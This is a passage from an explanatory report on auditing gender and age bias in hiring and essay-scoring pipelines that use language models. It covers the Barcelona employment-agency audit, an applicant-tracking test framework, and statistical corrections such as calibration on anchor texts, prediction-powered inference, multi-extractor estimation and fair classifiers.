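They also found that switching off part of a system to locate bias can mislead auditors. Replacing the video with blank frames reduced the gap in false positives to zero, but only because the classifier then flagged every clip, harmless or not.

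### Equal hiring rates in Barcelona

An auditor who looks only at the final outcome can draw the wrong conclusion even from a large sample. Galdón-Clavell audited Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, using about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies from 2017 to 2022. Agency staff search a commercial platform for candidates, review the results and send shortlists to employers. The audit does not describe a language model that extracts features, so it is evidence about auditing in stages rather than about extractor bias.

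Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not significant. Galdón-Clavell found five disparities behind these totals:

- For jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000, staff shortlisted 7.43% of women and 9.45% of men.
- For full-time jobs, they shortlisted 9.00% of women and 11.87% of men.
- Among candidates aged 46 to 55, they shortlisted 10.4% of women and 13.3% of men.
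- Women's profiles matched vacancies with lower minimum salaries in 15 of 20 sectors. Across all sectors, the average difference was €1,147 a year.
- The records contained no candidates aged 55 or over, who make up 15.6% of the city's labour force.

The hiring total did not show the pay gap because it counts a woman hired for a poorly paid part-time job the same as a man hired for a well-paid full-time one. An employer that uses a two-stage pipeline with one extractor for many kinds of job could similarly interview men and women at equal rates overall but favour men for the better-paid jobs.

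The audit doesn't show what caused the disparities. The data included nothing on candidates' skills or experience, and the agency kept no record of the search terms its staff used. The platform lets staff filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody recorded how often they did so. Candidates over 55 may be missing because someone removed them from the dataset. Gender was missing from 24% of records, which could distort every comparison between men and women if people who left it blank had different chances from those who filled it in.

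The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so audits in those two years would have reached quite different conclusions. Shortlisting rates for both sexes roughly halved over the same period, which makes it hard to tell whether the process became fairer.

### A framework for testing applicant-tracking systems

Auditors could not use the Barcelona records to separate the effect of a candidate's sex from that of differences in experience, but they can do so with fictitious candidates. Yashwant and colleagues designed their framework so that a company could generate new candidates whenever it changes its matching model. Their results, described earlier, only illustrate the method.

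The framework uses nine statistics. Three measure how much a cue changes candidates' scores, ranks and places on the shortlist. Two measure how many shortlisted candidates keep their places, and four measure whether qualified candidates still rank highest. The company sets the pass marks before it sees any results, so it can't adjust the marks to get the answer it wants.

Some of the fictitious candidates are unqualified, which helps the audit detect bias in a candidate's favor. Suppose a system raises the score of everyone with a male name. An audit that used only qualified candidates and looked for people who lost their places might find nothing wrong. Including unqualified candidates can reveal that the system promotes some of them because of their names.

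Most of the example's variants change several cues at once, which other auditors should avoid. The only variant with a statistically significant change in score presented the candidate as an older woman with a disability instead of a young man without one, so the change can't be attributed to sex, age or disability alone.

The check that rewriting a résumé has not altered its qualifications is circular because it uses the change in the résumé's similarity to the job, which is also the measure of bias. A large change could mean that the ranker is biased or that the rewritten résumé describes a weaker candidate. Having people compare the two versions would be a better check.

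The overall risk score can hide a serious failure. Each failed test adds three points and each borderline result adds one, and the total is divided by the maximum possible. In the example, a system that failed all nine tests for one variant and passed everything else would score 27 out of 270, or 10%. The framework labels any score below 15% as low risk, although its report would also list the variant that failed.

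### Where the corrections act

Some faults, such as a token limit that is too low, are easy to fix once an audit has found them. Of the corrections covered earlier, redaction changes the text and erasure changes the embeddings. The remaining corrections adjust scores, statistical estimates or the final decision rule.

| Correction | What it changes | Human scores or outcome labels | Group labels |
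|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration on anchor texts | Feature scores | 30 to 100 scored texts | Only to remove a gap between groups |
| Rescoring after an update | Detects changes in scores | None for detection, new calibration if scores move | None if the sample includes swapped pairs |
| Correction with a human-scored sample | Estimated gaps and weights | Often several hundred | To estimate a gap between groups |
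| Correction with several extractors | Estimated gaps and weights | None | To estimate a gap between groups |
| Fair classifier on a model's probabilities | Decision rule | Thousands of outcome labels | For training, but not for decisions |

### Calibrating scores on anchor texts

Anchor texts are files that people have already scored. The designer has the extractor score them too, then uses the differences to adjust the extractor's other scores. The simplest adjustment adds the average difference to every score, so if the extractor averages half a point below the human graders, every score goes up by half a point.

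Sunkavalli tested this on the Brazilian practice essays, which are scored from 0 to 1,000. Without calibration, the models' typical error against the human scores was 191 points. Adding the average difference reduced it to 167 with 10 anchor essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. Fitting a straight line from the models' scores to the human ones reduced it to 154. Matching the whole distribution of scores only reduced it to 178, because 100 essays were too few to estimate the distribution well.

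The improvement matters most when a fixed cut-off applies. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays had a passing score from humans but a failing one from Amazon's Nova Lite. Calibration with 100 anchors cut this to 10%, but the share of essays that wrongly passed rose from 1% to 16%, so the model still misclassified about a quarter of the essays.

Calibration removes the extractor's general severity but not a gap between groups. Suppose the extractor marks down only group B, by 0.2 points, and a fifth of the anchors come from group B. The average difference is 0.04, so every applicant gains 0.04 and group B is still 0.2 behind. Calibrating each group separately would close the gap, but the employer would need to know every applicant's group and give different final scores to people with the same raw score, which the law may forbid.

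### Rescoring a fixed sample after each update

Calibration stops working when the language model changes, as the large shifts between versions showed. A designer can detect a shift by keeping a fixed set of texts and scoring them again with the new version. In Sunkavalli's tests, 20 essays were enough to detect each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time, with false alarms in 4% to 6% of cases. Detecting the smallest shift, 19 points, took about 100 essays.

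Comparing average scores worked better than checking agreement with human graders. For the largest shift among Anthropic's models, checking agreement had a 77% chance of detecting the shift with 20 essays and a 93% chance with 50. It also did not show whether scores had gone up or down, which a designer needs to know to correct them.

After that update, a group of students whose writing had not changed would have seemed to decline by 133 points. Calibrating each version on 100 anchor essays reduced the apparent decline to about zero on average, though any single calibration could be off by up to about 13 points in either direction.

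These checks are cheap. Sunkavalli made 110,571 requests to language models for about $460, so scoring 100 texts three times would cost little more than a dollar at the same average price. The main expense is having people score the anchor texts.

Sunkavalli had no information about the essay writers, so the study measures changes in severity but not in bias. An update could leave average scores the same while raising men's and lowering women's. An employer could check for this by scoring pairs of applications that differ only in cues to gender, before and after the update. If the score difference within pairs grows, the new version is more biased on those files. This test requires no data on real applicants' gender.

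### Correcting estimates with human labels

Another approach leaves individual scores alone and corrects the averages or weights calculated from them. The simplest version needs human scores for a random sample:

corrected average = model's average for everyone + average of (human score − model score) in the sample

In the earlier example, women write slightly more clearly than men, but the extractor scores them too low. The model's averages are 3.2 for women and 3.3 for men. In the random sample, human scores average 0.2 higher than the model's for women and the same as the model's for men. Adding these differences to the model's averages gives 3.4 for women and 3.3 for men, which correctly places women ahead.

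*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) describes a family of methods based on this idea, including design-based supervised learning and prediction-powered inference. The methods also work for regression weights. They require no assumptions about the model's errors, which can be large and differ between groups. But the human scores must be correct, and the researcher must control each file's chance of entering the sample. The researcher can sample more files from a small group if the calculation accounts for it.

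This check requires people to score many files. If the differences between human and model scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, scoring 200 files from each group gives a margin of error of about 0.16 points on the gap between the groups. That is too wide to confirm a true gap of 0.1 points, which would take around 500 files from each group.

### Using several extractors instead

Egami and Shin propose combining the answers of at least three imperfect extractors when human labels are too expensive. Suppose three models each answer yes or no to whether an application shows leadership. There are eight possible patterns of answers, and their frequencies add up to 100%, so the data provide seven independent figures. There are also seven unknowns: the true share of applicants with leadership, and each model's true-positive and false-positive rates. If the models' errors are independent,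 and at least one model is known to be better than chance, we can solve for all seven.

We can then correct the share of yes answers. If a model says yes for 80% of applicants who have shown leadership and 10% of those who haven't, and says yes for 45% of women overall, the true share among women is

(0.45 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.50

Applied to a single applicant, the same formula would turn a yes into 1.29 and a no into −0.14. These numbers average out correctly over many people but make no sense as individual scores.

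Language models often make the same mistakes, so Egami and Shin allow error rates to vary with characteristics that the researcher can observe, such as a text's length, style or embedding. Their method still depends on the assumption that the models' errors are independent among texts that share these characteristics and the same true answer. If all three models miss leadership in the same women's files for a reason these characteristics don't capture, the method will treat their agreement as evidence that the women lack it. With three models, the researcher can't test the assumption from the answers alone. A fourth model allows a partial test, because the answers then provide more figures than there are unknowns.

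The method works very well when the assumption holds. Egami and Shin simulated a study of 12,973 political advertisements in which the true regression coefficient was 1.314. Estimates based on the majority answer of three models were off by 0.186 on average, and only 1.8% of their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value. The new method was off by 0.002, and 94.8% of its intervals contained the true value, compared with 53.8% for a majority vote among 15 models.

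The simulation made the errors independent by design. A harder test used real language-model labels for 1,412 online complaints in China to study whether accusing officials of wrongdoing affected the chance that a complaint was reported to higher authorities. The table shows the estimated effect of an accusation and how often, when the researchers resampled the data, the 95% intervals contained the result from human labels.

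| Method | Estimate | Intervals containing the human-label result |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels for every complaint | −1.04 | – |
| One language model at a time | −1.87 to −0.39 | 15% to 57% |
| Language models plus 500 human labels | −1.28 | 98% |
| Three language models, no human labels | −0.84 | 86% |

The new method did much better than any single model, but its intervals still missed the human-label result too often. Correlated errors are a likely reason, since two of the three models were versions of GPT-4. Egami and Shin recommend choosing models from different families.

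These corrections are more useful for auditing a pipeline than for running it. They can estimate the true gap in clarity between men and women, or the weight a feature would have if it were measured perfectly. But the live classifier still receives noisy scores, and a smaller weight predicts better when the noise is random. Using the corrected weight could therefore make the classifier's predictions worse.

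### A fair classifier on a closed model's probabilities

The last correction changes the decision rule. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* describes a method for commercial language models that give users the probabilities of their answers but no access to their internal activity. To predict income fairly, for example, the designer asks the model how likely a person is to earn more than $50,000. In further prompts, the designer asks how likely the person is to be a man or a woman, given each income level. The answers are combined into four probabilities, one for each pairing of sex and income level.

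A logistic regression adjusts these probabilities to fit the training data. A fairness algorithm then finds an accurate decision rule that keeps the gap between groups below a chosen limit. In theory, if the adjusted probabilities are accurate, the best fair classifier can be built from them alone.

The method worked with GPT-4o and three open models on five datasets. On one set of income data, the four probabilities kept their advantage over both embeddings and the original table only with fewer than 1,000 training examples. With more data, their results stopped improving and the other features overtook them. The loss of accuracy grows as the designer demands a smaller gap, and it differs between datasets.

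The method deliberately puts group information into the features, whereas a rubric is meant to keep it out. The method usually helped, but one exception was predicting occupations from biographies, where the model's probabilities for 28 occupations already revealed a person's sex with 87.7% accuracy.

If the designer chooses equalized odds as the fairness rule, the correction also inherits any bias in the labels. Demographic parity avoids this problem but has the drawback described earlier when the groups really differ.

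### When the organisation doesn't know people's groups

The fair classifier makes decisions without group labels, but its developers trained it on 2,000 to 20,000 people whose groups they knew. Few employers have reliable group labels for that many people. Guessing groups from names is a poor substitute, as the study of North Carolina voters showed.

An employer with no group data can still run correspondence tests, inspect the weights and monitor swapped pairs after each update. It could also ask a sample of applicants to state their group voluntarily, and store the answers separately from their applications. If 250 people from each group agreed and human graders scored their files, the employer would have about an 80% chance of detecting a 0.2-point difference between the groups in the extractor's average error, again assuming the errors typically vary by 0.8 points. These 500 people would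 usually be too few to test for a 10-percentage-point gap in true-positive rates, because only some of them would be qualified.
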